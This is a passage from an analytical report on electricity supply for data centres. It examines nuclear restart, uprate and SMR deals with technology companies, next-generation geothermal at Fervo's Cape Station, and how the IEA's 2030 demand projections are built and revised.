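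The Crane plant also needed a grid connection. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights from a Philadelphia plant. The region's net gain could be less than Crane's 835 MW if the Philadelphia plant would otherwise have kept running.

If Constellation meets its target, the restart will take about three years from contract to first electricity. That is quick for nuclear power and shorter than the average wait for a gas turbine, but few companies can copy it because a closed reactor can restart only if it has not been dismantled. Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) counts only three US plants that owners are trying to revive.

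### Upgrades and life extensions

Operators can often get more power from a working reactor through an uprate, which means replacing equipment such as turbines and generators or running the reactor itself at a higher output. Uprates add supply without a new site, but usually in small amounts. Google's deal with Constellation, for example, averages about 80 MW per reactor.

Both of Constellation's autumn deals run for 20 years (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*). Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* values the 890 MW Google deal at $4.3 billion. If all of that pays for the upgrades, they cost about $4,800 per kilowatt, more than twice the IEA's figure for a 100 MW gas turbine. But a reactor's fuel is much cheaper than gas, and the IEA's figure doesn't include spare turbines.

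Constellation expects the Amazon contract to support $3 billion of investment at Calvert Cliffs, in Maryland (World Nuclear News, *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal*, 2026). Dividing that by 190 MW would give a misleading cost per kilowatt, because the agreement also supports a longer life for the whole plant. A life extension doesn't add to today's supply, but it prevents a later loss if the owner would otherwise have closed the plant, which is less plausible when electricity prices are high.

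The same doubt applies to upgrades. In November, *PSEG Power plans 200-MW nuclear uprate as company eyes data center deals* (Howland, 2026) reported on a plan to expand the Salem plant in New Jersey. If owners plan upgrades before they have a data centre customer, some of the capacity in the Constellation deals might have been added without them. This is only weak evidence, since PSEG Power may be counting on such a customer.

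One of Salem's units also faces a long outage because of degraded equipment. A data centre whose PPA was with that unit alone would need power from other plants during the outage.

### Susquehanna and the electricity left for others

The Susquehanna nuclear plant, also in Pennsylvania, was already running when Amazon's cloud company agreed in 2025 to buy up to 1,920 MW from its owner, Talen Energy. In November 2026, Talen Energy's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026) still counted the contract towards the company's income through 2036.

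Critics of such deals object that if Amazon takes a reactor's output, everyone else has to find electricity elsewhere, perhaps from older and more expensive plants. Emissions can rise too, even though the buyer reports using nuclear power. At 90% of full output, 1,920 MW of capacity would generate about 15 TWh a year. Replacing that with gas plants like those in Day and Chediak's estimate would emit about 7 million tonnes of CO2.

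One reply is that the data centre causes the shortage, not the contract. Suppose a region has 100 GW of power plants and needs 99 GW, including reserves. A new 2 GW data centre would leave it 1 GW short, whether the owner signed a PPA with an existing reactor or bought power from the utility. If the owner instead paid to restart a closed 2 GW reactor, the region would have 102 GW and need 101 GW.

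The arithmetic in this reply is correct, but it assumes the data centre would have come to the region anyway. If the reactor's power attracted the data centre, the deal contributed to the shortage. The example also shows why a company shouldn't get credit for "bringing its own power" when it has only bought the output of an existing plant.

The IEA instead replies that new demand can lower prices where a region has spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed costs. A long contract can also give a reactor's owner the confidence to invest in more output later.

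The Susquehanna deal is hard to defend by pointing to spare capacity, though, because the plant is in PJM, where capacity prices had already reached the limit set by the auction rules. At that limit, more demand reduces the region's reserves instead of raising the price further. Below it, even a small price increase is expensive because it applies to all the capacity sold. In a region that buys 100 GW, an extra $10 per megawatt-day costs customers $365 million a year.

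Buyers seem to expect capacity in PJM to stay valuable. Under its November agreement, Talen will sell 750 MW of capacity from its Guernsey plant to an unnamed buyer for seven years from 2029, at about $100 million a year, or roughly $365 per megawatt-day. The buyer may have nothing to do with data centres, but the deal is another long contract for existing capacity.

### Geothermal contracts and Fervo's first plant

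Conventional geothermal plants need underground reservoirs of hot water or steam, which occur in only a few places. Next-generation methods are meant to work where the rock is hot but holds little water or water can't flow through it. In an enhanced geothermal system, a company drills deep wells and forces water into the rock to open small cracks. It then pumps cold water down one well, and the water heats up as it passes through the cracks and comes up another well. At the surface, the heat drives a turbine.

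Geothermal contracts with technology companies are small but mostly add supply. Google signed a PPA with Ormat Technologies in 2026 for up to 150 MW of new geothermal capacity. Meta has a PPA with Sage Geosystems for up to 150 MW from next-generation plants. Together, the two deals equal at most 4% of the capacity in the existing-reactor deals.

In April the IEA expected the first commercial next-generation geothermal project to start supplying electricity in 2026 or 2027. That project is Cape Station in Utah. Its American developer, Fervo Energy, connected the first unit to the grid on 24 September 2026 and began commercial operation six days later, one day before its contract deadline. The unit produced 33 MW after supplying its own pumps and other equipment, and took 23 months to build. Fervo expects two more units of the same size by 1 January 2027 and another 400 MW in 2028.

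Official records show that Cape Station works, but they cover very little operation so far. Barnard (2026), in *Fervo Has Reached Commercial Scale. What Has It Established?*, found that the plant reported 726 MWh of net generation for September. That equals 22 hours at full output, but it was generated over about a week of start-up and testing.

The government's list of power plants also gives the unit a lower summer capacity of 30 MW, because hot weather makes it less efficient. A 1 GW data centre would need 34 such units in summer, not counting spares. Fervo says it has binding PPAs for more than 1 GW across all its projects, about 30 times what its first unit at Cape Station can produce.

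Cost is the larger uncertainty. Barnard concludes that Fervo has yet to show a competitive cost over a plant's lifetime, and Canary Media's *In global first, a next-gen geothermal plant goes live* also lists high costs as a barrier for the industry. The rock around the wells cools as water carries its heat away, so an owner may have to drill new wells to maintain output. The cost of Cape Station's electricity will depend strongly on how soon that happens, which can't be determined from a few months of operation.

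## Conditional agreements: small modular reactors

Restarts and upgrades can add only a limited amount of nuclear power, so a large increase would require new reactors. Technology companies have mostly turned to small modular reactors (SMRs), which produce up to about 300 MW each, compared with 1,000 MW or more for a typical large reactor. By the IEA's count, plans to supply data centres with SMRs had reached 45 GW by early 2026. In October, none of the new land-based designs had entered commercial service in the western world, according to *Mapped*, Gerrard's (2026) survey of SMR projects.

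### How factory production could cut costs

An SMR produces electricity the way other nuclear plants do. Splitting uranium atoms releases heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine. Some designs use water as a coolant, as most existing reactors do, while others use helium, liquid sodium or molten salt.

Engineers made reactors large because many costs grow more slowly than output. A plant four times the size doesn't need four times as many guards or control rooms. By a common rule of thumb, cost rises with capacity to the power of 0.6. A 1,200 MW reactor would cost 2.3 times as much as a 300 MW one, so the small reactor would cost 74% more per kilowatt.

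SMR makers hope to recover that difference through repetition. Factory workers would make the same parts many times, and crews would mostly assemble them at the site. A shorter construction period would also reduce the interest that the owner pays before the plant earns anything. A simple model of this learning assumes that each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of the next unit by a fixed share $r$:

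$$C_n = C_1\, n^{\log_2(1-r)}$$

Here $C_1$ is the cost of the first unit and $C_n$ the cost of the $n$th. The table shows how many 300 MW reactors a maker would have to build before the cost per kilowatt fell to that of the 1,200 MW reactor.

| Saving with each doubling | 300 MW reactors needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 1,800 |
| 10% | 39 |
| 15% | 11 |
| 20% | 6 |

The result depends almost entirely on the learning rate, which nobody has measured for a factory-built reactor. The model also assumes that large reactors never get cheaper, which favours SMRs.

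Ontario's plan for four 300 MW reactors at Darlington, near Toronto, assumes that costs will fall quickly after the first reactor. In 2025 the provincial government approved a budget of C$20.9 billion, with C$6.1 billion for the first reactor, C$1.6 billion for shared facilities and the rest for the other three reactors. Those three would each cost about 28% less than the first, which implies a learning rate of nearly 20%. Part of the saving may come from design work that the owner pays for only once.

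The whole project would cost about C$17,400 (roughly US$12,500) per kilowatt. Spread over 60 years at a 7% cost of capital, with the reactors running at 90% of full output, construction alone would cost about US$113 per megawatt-hour. That is more than the full cost of onsite gas power in the United States, which was $89 to $109 by the simple calculation.

### What a data centre would gain

An SMR could supply low-emissions power around the clock, as existing reactors do, and could be built closer to its customer. The American developer X-energy expects its 80 MW reactor, the Xe-100, to need an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for a conventional US reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). X-energy bases this estimate on fuel particles with coatings designed to hold in radioactive material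 even at very high temperatures.

Building a reactor beside a data centre would avoid long transmission lines, but the site would still need backup. A 1 GW load needs 13 Xe-100s running at once. If each were available 90% of the time and failed independently, the owner would have to install 23 to keep the expected shortfall below five minutes a year. Ten spare reactors would be far more expensive than spare gas turbines, so most sites would probably keep a grid connection or use another source of backup.

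### The rise from 25 to 45 GW

The IEA reports that SMR capacity planned for data centres grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW, but it dates the later figure inconsistently. The executive summary by Spencer and colleagues gives the end of 2025, a later chapter puts the entire 20 GW increase in January 2026, and the IEA's April launch statement gives 45 GW as the total "today". The January date is probably a drafting error, because the chart beside it covers deals from January 2025 to January 2026.

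A count ending in December 2025 would leave out the agreements with the developers Oklo and TerraPower that Meta announced in January 2026. These cover about 4 GW, a fifth of the increase.

Spencer and colleagues call the capacity "announced" and "planned" in one chapter and "contracted" in another, while the launch statement calls the deals conditional offtake agreements. "Planned" fits best because the chart's 15 deals for new reactors include four memoranda of understanding, which set out an intention to work together, and two pre-orders. Some of the deals don't name a data centre owner. Oklo's partner Vertiv, for example, makes power and cooling equipment.

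The largest entry is a plan by the American start-up Deep Fission for 12.5 GW of SMRs. If the IEA counted all of it, it accounts for 62.5% of the increase. Without it, the total would have grown by 7.5 GW to 32.5 GW, a rise of 30% instead of 80%.

The IEA does not state how much of Deep Fission's plan it counted, but the other deals on its list can be used to check. The next table combines capacities from the list with unit sizes the developers have announced.

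| Deal | Capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Fission | 12.5 GW | Company total |
| Meta and TerraPower | 2.8 GW | Eight plants of 345 MW |
| Google and Elementl Power | 1.8 GW | Three sites of at least 600 MW |
| Meta and Oklo | 1.2 GW | Upper limit |
| Last Energy | 0.6 GW | 30 reactors of 20 MW |
| Equinix and Stellaria | 0.5 GW | One reactor |
| Total | 19.4 GW | – |

The total is close to the IEA's 20 GW, but would be only 6.9 GW without Deep Fission. Without it, the remaining deals on the list would have to supply 13 GW, although many have no stated capacity. One of them involves X-energy, whose 5 GW purchase deal with Amazon dates from 2024 and was probably already in the earlier total. Even if the IEA counted that deal as new, a gap of about 8 GW would remain. The IEA therefore probably counted all or most of Deep Fission's plan.

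### Deep Fission's letters of intent

Deep Fission's 12.5 GW comes from letters of intent, which outline plans but usually don't commit either side to them. The company signed them with data centres, co-developers, industrial parks and other partners, so some of the capacity may not have been meant for data centres.

The company wants to lower small reactors into boreholes a mile deep, where the surrounding rock would shield them. Each reactor would produce 15 MW, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states in line for Deep Fission's underground SMRs*, so the 12.5 GW would require more than 800 reactors. In a separate announcement, the company and the data centre developer Endeavour said they planned to build 2 GW and expected the first reactors to operate in 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Deep Fission and Endeavour announce strategic partnership*.

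Deep Fission had aimed to start a nuclear chain reaction in its first unit by July 2026. It evidently missed that target, since the US Department of Energy approved its safety design agreement only around the start of August (Proctor, 2026, *DOE Approves Safety Design of Deep Fission's Underground SMR*). According to a later company release, its letters of intent have grown to as much as 18.5 GW, while it was still developing its first reactor project in Kansas. If the IEA counts the additional 6 GW in its next update, the pipeline will grow again without any new evidence that the reactors work.

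The earlier 25 GW may have the same weakness. The IEA's *Multiple signs point towards a new era for nuclear power* lists Oklo's agreement with the data centre company Switch, for up to 12 GW, as non-binding. If the IEA counted Oklo's deal and Deep Fission's letters in full, together they make up 24.5 GW, more than half of the 45 GW.

### How binding the other deals are

In some of the remaining deals, the buyer could easily afford the electricity but is not committed to buying it. Amazon has a right to buy power from the first 320 MW of X-energy's Cascade plant in Washington state, which could grow to 960 MW (Voltgrid News, *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR*, 2026). Amazon can decline the power if it is too expensive.

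Smaller developers rely on similar promises. Oklo has letters of intent with two data centre providers for up to 750 MW, according to Power Technology. NANO Nuclear, which plans to apply in 2028 for a licence to operate a small reactor in Illinois, has only non-binding agreements with data centres (Voltgrid News, *NANO Nuclear KRONOS*, 2026).

Buyers can also sign with several reactor developers and wait to see which one succeeds, much as data centre developers apply for grid connections in several places. Equinix, which rents out data centre space, appears on the IEA's list three times, with a different partner each time. The agreements don't show whether it wants all of those reactors.

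The firm contracts with existing reactors cover only 7.1 GW, but they are much better evidence of future supply than the conditional SMR agreements. Developers would have to build about a sixth of the planned SMR capacity to match them.

### From agreement to electricity

An agreement with a buyer can come early in a long process. In the United States, a developer usually has to complete the following steps, some of them at the same time:

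1. The developer chooses a site and prepares a design detailed enough for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to review.
2. The NRC checks the site and the preliminary design, then issues a construction permit. The developer needs a separate operating licence before it can load fuel. (Some projects apply for both approvals in a combined licence.)
3. The owner arranges financing and makes a final investment decision.
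4. The developer secures fuel, which for some designs requires new factories.
5. Builders complete the plant, and the operator tests it before connecting it to the grid.

Financing can become circular when the buyer's promise is conditional. A bank may want a firm customer before it lends, while the customer's obligation begins only after the plant has financing. Someone has to take the first risk, and so far governments have often done so.

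Fuel is another obstacle for several of the best-known designs. Ordinary reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5% uranium-235, the form that splits most easily. TerraPower, X-energy, Kairos and Oklo use HALEU, which is enriched to between 5% and 20% and which few companies can make. The French company Orano is planning a large enrichment plant in Tennessee, but it is designed to enrich uranium only up to 10%, and HALEU would need a separate facility later. The NRC's target for finishing its review of the first plant has moved from April to June 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *Orano's Project IKE* (2026). Water-cooled designs, such as Deep Fission's and those at Darlington, use conventional fuel and avoid this problem.

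### The main projects in late 2026

| Project | Size | Progress | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linglong One, China | 125 MW | Construction began in 2021 | – |
| Darlington, Ontario | First of four 300 MW reactors | Under construction | About 2030 |
| TerraPower, Wyoming | 345 MW | Under construction; seeking a new main contractor | 2031 |
| Kairos Hermes, Tennessee | Demonstration reactor that makes only heat | NRC construction permit in 2023 | – |
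| Oklo Aurora, Idaho | Up to 75 MW | Ground-breaking in 2025 | – |
| X-energy Long Mott, Texas | Four 80 MW reactors | NRC construction permit in November 2026; no final decision to build | Early 2030s |
| X-energy Cascade, Washington | Up to twelve 80 MW reactors | No NRC permit application | – |

In October, Gerrard said projects in Canada, China and the United States had reached construction or commissioning (testing before operation). Linglong One in China and Darlington in Canada both belong to state-owned companies and will supply their local grids. Neither project depends on a technology company's promise to buy its power.

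TerraPower's plant in Kemmerer is larger than the usual limit for an SMR, but the IEA includes the company's reactors in its count. TerraPower named the engineering firm Bechtel as its partner in 2020 and began construction in April 2026. In September the two companies parted, and TerraPower said it would seek new bids for the main construction contract (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). According to *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* (Meadows, 2026), they had failed to agree on terms for the next phase, and TerraPower had not named a replacement by mid-October.

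Bleizeffer (2026) reported in *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project* that TerraPower has kept its target of starting service in 2031. Bechtel is staying to finish a test facility, and other contractors are continuing the work, so the change need not cause an immediate delay. But the target is hard to trust while nobody has agreed to build the whole plant on known terms. Even if TerraPower meets it, the plant will start service 11 years after Bechtel was chosen.

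X-energy's Long Mott project would supply electricity and steam to a chemical plant owned by Dow. The NRC finished its safety review in 18 months and issued a construction permit, its third for an advanced reactor in 2026 (NRC, 2026). Dow expects to consider only a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and expects the project to start up in the early 2030s. Dow and X-energy signed their development agreement in 2023, so the safety review will be only a small part of the time from agreement to electricity.

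Kairos and Oklo have less experience than their order books suggest. Google has ordered six or seven reactors from Kairos, according to the IEA's earlier list, but Kairos will first test the technology in its Hermes reactor, which will not generate electricity. The NRC rejected Oklo's first licence application in 2022 because it lacked necessary information, but this did not prevent Oklo from reapplying.

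US regulators have approved a 300 MW reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, of the same design as the one planned for Darlington (Udinmwen, 2026, *America's first approved BWRX-300 could open a new nuclear race*). More orders for the design should help its maker, GE Vernova Hitachi, learn faster, unless different national rules force it to change the parts.

### The case for large buyers

Technology companies can afford expensive early reactors better than most utilities can. If power from one cost $150 per megawatt-hour, compared with $60 for cheap grid power in the United States, a data centre running at full load all year would pay about $0.8 million more per megawatt. That would be 7% to 8% of the revenue that Cleanview and SemiAnalysis expect a data centre to earn per megawatt. The same price increase would be much harder for a household or steelmaker to afford.

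At Darlington's cost per kilowatt, 45 GW of SMRs would cost about $560 billion. The largest cloud companies and their newer rivals planned $715 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone, according to Spencer and colleagues. But that spending would use almost all the cash their businesses generated, so to pay for the reactors they would have to borrow more, spread the cost over many years or leave most of the financing to others.

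Technology companies have also begun to invest directly in reactor makers. Udinmwen (2026), in *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*, notes that X-energy has received a $500 million investment as well as its 5 GW purchase deal. Equity is more useful at this stage than another letter of intent because it pays for design work and licensing before a plant can earn money from a PPA.

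A large order book could lower costs more if it went to only a few designs. The planned 45 GW equals 150 reactors of 300 MW, far more than the 39 needed in the earlier example at a 10% learning rate. But the IEA lists at least ten reactor developers. If the orders were divided equally among ten designs, each developer would build 15 reactors, and the last would cost about 34% less than the first, short of the 43% reduction the small reactor would need to match the large one.

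*Blue Energy, GE Vernova Advance ‘Gas Bridge’ Model to Unlock Nuclear Finance* (Patel, 2026) describes another proposal, in which the two companies and the data centre developer Crusoe would start with gas and add reactors later to reduce the financing risk. The data centre could open before the reactors were ready, but its owner would still need scarce gas turbines. If the reactors became too expensive, the gas plant could remain the main source of power.

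### Past cancellations and overruns

NuScale's project for a group of Utah utilities shows how quickly conditional customers can leave. NuScale, an American SMR developer, planned six reactors totalling 462 MW. The project's target price rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour in early 2023, even with federal subsidies, and its estimated cost reached $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt. The developers had not signed up enough utilities to buy the output and cancelled the project in November 2023, before building any reactors.

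A hyperscaler might have accepted NuScale's price of $89 per megawatt-hour, so the project's cancellation is stronger evidence about the reliability of early cost estimates than about what technology companies will pay. Deep Fission now expects its power to cost $50 to $70 per megawatt-hour, about the price NuScale's customers were first quoted.

Factory-made parts have not always prevented overruns. Two conventional reactors finished at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 used large prefabricated modules, but they opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. SMR makers argue that smaller plants are simpler to build, but a first unit can still have an unfinished design, inexperienced suppliers and parts that don't fit.

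In *Data centers powered by next-gen nuclear?* (2026), which the website nuclear-news reposted from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Langabeer and Ramana make a broader case against the deals. They note that Google and Kairos have not disclosed the terms of their power purchase, and that Australian estimates put the cost of SMR electricity far above that of solar and wind. They also warn that government loan guarantees encourage risky projects, because developers don't bear the full cost of failure.

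The cost comparison is less decisive for a data centre that wants low-emissions power at every hour, because an SMR might compete in the hours that are expensive to cover with wind, solar and batteries. But a reactor built only to fill those gaps would sit idle much of the time, making each unit of its electricity more expensive.

Castilho (2026) reports in *Trying to Get Away From Gas Turbines, Data Centers Place Their Hopes* that some experts also question whether SMRs for data centres will break through or mainly benefit from publicity. An announcement can make a company look committed to clean power long before it has to pay for any. The investment in X-energy is evidence of more serious interest, though it is small compared with the cost of building several gigawatts of capacity.

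### If technology companies withdraw

Spencer and colleagues expect the first commercial SMRs to start around 2030. They warn that it would be a "serious setback" if technology companies withdrew, because the agreements do not yet have firm financing. They also expect public money to be important in reducing the risk of early projects and attracting private investors.

The project dates suggest that a first small modular reactor could open around 2030, but that a large supply to data centres would probably come later. Darlington is due around 2030, and TerraPower's plant and Long Mott would follow in the early 2030s. Cascade would open in late 2033 if X-energy applied for a permit in early 2027, waited 18 months for approval and then took five years to build the plant.

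If technology companies withdrew, it would probably harm these later plants more than the first few. Darlington and Linglong One have public owners, Long Mott has an industrial customer, and both Long Mott and Kemmerer have support from the US government. The makers need many more orders to bring their costs down, and those are the orders technology companies can still cancel most easily.

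## Projections to 2030: how the bottlenecks enter the forecast

In its central projection, the Base Case, the IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly double the 485 TWh of 2025. Small modular reactors are unlikely to supply much electricity before then. The IEA calculates projected demand from the number of servers the computer industry expects to ship, and the equations have no term for grid connections, turbines or transformers. Shortages of power equipment affect the forecast mainly through the analysts' judgement about inputs and cases.

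### From shipped servers to terawatt-hours

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed the method over two decades. Spencer and colleagues apply it in four steps:

1. They estimate how many servers are in use from yearly shipments and an assumed working life. The research firms IDC and Omdia supply most of the shipment figures. Storage drives and network equipment get separate estimates.
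2. They divide the equipment among regions and among three kinds of data centre: hyperscale, co-location and enterprise (sites that organisations run for their own use).
3. They work out how much power the equipment draws on average.
4. They multiply the result by each kind of site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), which adds cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply.

For servers, the third step uses this formula:

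$$P = P_{\text{idle}} + u\,(P_{\max} - P_{\text{idle}})$$

Here $P_{\text{idle}}$ is the power a server draws when doing no useful work, $P_{\max}$ is its maximum draw in operation and $u$ is its utilisation rate. Suppose a server draws 3 kilowatts idle and 10 at most, with a utilisation rate of 60%. It draws 7.2 kilowatts on average, and at a PUE of 1.2 it needs about 76 MWh a year. If the utilisation rate rose to 80%, it would need 90 MWh.

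The next table shows how the inputs combine in the Base Case. The capacity utilisation and the changes are calculated from the IEA's totals.

| Input or result | 2025 | 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed computing equipment | 82 GW | 174 GW | × 2.12 |
| Capacity utilisation of that equipment | 49% | 48% | × 0.98 |
| Power usage effectiveness | 1.38 | 1.29 | × 0.93 |
| Electricity use | 485 TWh | 945 TWh | × 1.95 |

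Almost all of the growth comes from installing more equipment. Better cooling and power supplies reduce the 2030 total by about 65 TWh, from the 1,010 TWh it would reach if the PUE stayed at its 2025 level.

AI-focused data centres account for about two-thirds of the increase, and their electricity use more than triples to around 465 TWh. Yearly shipments of AI chips grow less, by a factor of 2.2, but electricity use depends on all the servers running, including those from earlier years. By 2030 manufacturers would be shipping about 20 GW of AI servers a year, not counting the power needed for cooling.

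### The other three cases

| Case | Main assumption | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Stronger AI adoption; bottlenecks ease over time | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| Base | Central view of demand, investment and bottlenecks | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI as the Base Case, met with less energy | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, weaker investment and local delays | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

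In the High Efficiency Case, data centres use 77 TWh less in 2030 than in the Base Case. Enterprise sites use 106 TWh less, while hyperscale and co-location sites use slightly more. Much of the saving therefore seems to come from moving work out of companies' own server rooms, which in the Base Case still have a PUE of 1.71 in 2030, compared with 1.10 for hyperscale sites. In the Headwinds Case, by contrast, enterprise sites use 42 TWh more than in the Base Case.

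The IEA calls its 2035 figures exploratory. A later chapter gives a wider range for that year, 700 to 1,700 TWh, which doesn't match the table. The wider range may be left over from the 2025 report. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*, which covered that earlier report, described an outcome for 2035 as much as 45% above the central one, or about 1,700 TWh. In the 2026 report, Lift-Off is 37% above the Base Case.

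### Why record investment did not raise the Base Case

In April 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The data table in the 2026 report has the same number, even though the leading cloud companies had announced a 75% increase in capital spending for 2026.

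The Base Case already implied spending on this scale, with investment in data centres of $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030, or $780 billion a year. The $715 billion that the companies plan to spend in 2026 is slightly below that average, and some of it will go on things other than data centres. Higher prices also absorb part of the increase in spending, because a company that pays several times as much for memory spends more without installing more servers.

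Funding may not last, either. AI companies that normally have plenty of cash issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. Shares in newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius rose 110% between March and October 2025, then lost almost all of that gain by February 2026. Only about 20% of the $3.9 trillion is for energy, so a fall in confidence about AI profits could slow construction even where power is available.

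The IEA's Base Case already assumes a lot of construction, with the capacity of hyperscale and co-location sites doubling from 85 GW to 171 GW by 2030. If developers built every commercial data centre planned at the start of 2026, installed capacity would at least double, so the list of planned projects doesn't point to a much higher figure for 2030.

The bottlenecks mainly lowered the highest case. In the 2025 report's Lift-Off Case, electricity use tripled by 2030, which would be about 1,250 TWh. The new Lift-Off figure is about 240 TWh lower and only 7% above the Base Case. The IEA explains that physical shortages and local opposition make very fast growth less likely in the next few years. The shortage of AI memory also directly limits server shipments in the model.

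This is a reasonable way to treat a shortage, since a limit on supply rules out the highest outcomes first. It is harder to judge whether the Base Case should have stayed unchanged. The IEA argues that strong demand and tight supply roughly balance, but it doesn't quantify either effect. Two large changes could have cancelled out, or the analysts could have seen too little evidence to change a number they had published a year earlier.

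### Regional forecasts are weaker

Developers plan almost 10 GW of data centres in the Middle East, but in the Base Case the region's capacity grows only from 0.4 to 0.7 GW by 2030. One finished gigawatt-scale campus would exceed the projection for the whole region. In the European Union, planned projects amount to 2.3 times existing capacity, while Europe's capacity grows by about 60% in the Base Case.

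Most of the planned Middle Eastern sites are at a very early stage, which justifies some caution. The method also tends to keep new servers where the market already is. It divides them among regions using IDC's regional figures, data centre revenues, project databases and a World Bank index of digital adoption from 2016. An error in this division would shift electricity use between regions but would not change the world total much, because chip production limits how many servers can be made.

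The United States and China account for nearly 80% of the growth in the Base Case. By 2030, electricity use rises from 224 to 426 TWh in American data centres and from 117 to 277 TWh in Chinese ones. The forecast for China is vulnerable to a change of policy. Senior officials there have warned against overinvestment, and developers have cancelled many projects.

### The possible upside after 2030

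In the Base Case, electricity use grows by about 14% a year until 2030 and then by 5% a year until 2035. The yearly increase falls from 92 TWh to 50 TWh. The industry projections used in the model cover about five years, so the later slowdown is based on the IEA's own assumptions.

Growth would slow somewhat if server shipments stopped rising. If shipments held steady at 20 GW a year and servers lasted five years, the capacity of AI servers in use would level off at 100 GW, because each new batch would only replace an old one. But manufacturers are now building memory and turbine capacity that will come online around the end of the decade. If they keep expanding, shipments could keep rising just as power becomes easier to get, which is why Spencer and colleagues see a possible upside after 2030.

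Demand for AI could support that growth. Major AI providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people are giving AI harder tasks. Generating video or running an agent, which works through many steps by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

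The IEA bases its forecast on servers, so it doesn't have to guess how many questions people will ask or how much energy each answer will need. More efficient software lowers the forecast only if companies respond by buying fewer servers or leaving them idle more often. So far they have used the savings to offer more AI.

### Where the electricity would come from

| Source | Generation for data centres in 2030 | Share |
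|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 360 TWh | 35% |
| Natural gas | About 340 TWh | 33% |
| Coal | About 205 TWh | 20% |
| Nuclear | Nearly 120 TWh | 12% |
| Total | About 1,025 TWh | 100% |

The IEA gives the generation from renewables, gas and nuclear power, coal's approximate share, and a total of "over 1 000 TWh". The remaining figures in the table follow from those. (It rounds the gas share to around 30%.)

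Generators have to produce about 80 TWh more than data centres use, because power plants consume some of their own output and power lines lose some as heat. The difference between the generation and consumption figures therefore does not represent growth.

Renewables grow by more than 200 TWh from their 2025 level, and gas more than doubles. Coal remains important mainly because of China. Nuclear power grows by about 45 TWh, which is what 5.7 GW of reactors would produce at 90% of full output. That is less than the 7.1 GW in the technology companies' contracts with existing plants, so the 2030 projection can be met without small modular reactors.

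### Onsite gas in 2030

The IEA projects that 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas plants will serve 9 to 20 GW of demand in 2030, which fits its estimate of 30% to 70% spare capacity. Dividing 15 GW by 1.7 gives 8.8 GW, and dividing 27 GW by 1.3 gives 20.8 GW. The low end of the demand range therefore combines the lowest plant capacity with the highest spare percentage, and the high end does the reverse, which makes the range as wide as possible.

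At a 70% load factor, onsite plants serving 9 to 20 GW would generate 55 to 123 TWh a year, or 16% to 36% of the gas power in the 2030 mix. Data centres would still get most of their gas power from the grid.

The IEA also estimates that onsite projects in the United States could cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data centre capacity. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures. US capacity grows by 48 GW in the Base Case, and 6% to 13% of that is only 3 to 6 GW, although most of the 9 to 20 GW is supposed to be in the United States. The percentages fit better as a share of worldwide growth, which is 112 GW. Onsite plants in the United States would then serve about 7 to 15 GW, or 14% to 30% of US growth.

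Even 30% is well below the more than half that SemiAnalysis predicts for 2028. SemiAnalysis also tracks 75 GW of equipment orders, almost three times the IEA's high estimate, which suggests the IEA's range could prove too low even if some of the machines arrive after 2030. However, progress at most sites appeared slow in early 2026, which suggests the range could prove too high.

Neither view implies that developers will build everything they have announced. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to emit around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about as much as BloombergNEF estimates for the planned American onsite plants alone.

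### Batteries in 2030

The IEA expects the capacity of large battery systems at data centres to grow from about 5 GW in 2025 to 20 to 25 GW in 2030. This doesn't include the batteries in uninterruptible power supplies, whose capacity it expects to grow by more than 100 GW, in step with the data centres. About half of the large-system capacity, 10 to 12 GW, would be in the United States, where the grid would have more than 90 GW of other large batteries.

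The batteries could provide useful flexibility. If the 48 GW of new American capacity ran at full power, the average 26% cut in the Duke University study's 76 GW case would be about 12 GW. The batteries could cover nearly all of that until their charge ran out. How long they would last depends on their size in gigawatt-hours, which a projection in gigawatts doesn't specify, and on how much charge their owners reserve for power swings and outages.

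### How the 2025 projection has fared

If data centres' electricity use had grown at a constant percentage rate from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, it would have reached about 476 TWh in 2025. The IEA's estimate for that year is 2% higher. One year is a weak test of a six-year forecast, particularly when companies had ordered many of the servers before the forecast appeared.

Company reports offer a more independent check. The electricity use of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta grew by 20% in 2024. These companies run their own data centres and rent space in others, so the closest comparison is the IEA's estimate of 19% growth for hyperscale and co-location sites combined. The agreement is encouraging, though Amazon's figure is an estimate. The model gives another 19% growth for 2025, which can be checked against the companies' later reports.

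Euronews reported in November that data centres could use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, a figure from the Stated Policies Scenario of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. The word "use" suggests that this is consumption, in which case the IEA has raised its central figure by only about 5% in seven months, almost to the level of April's Lift-Off Case. If it is generation, the forecast is the same as in April.

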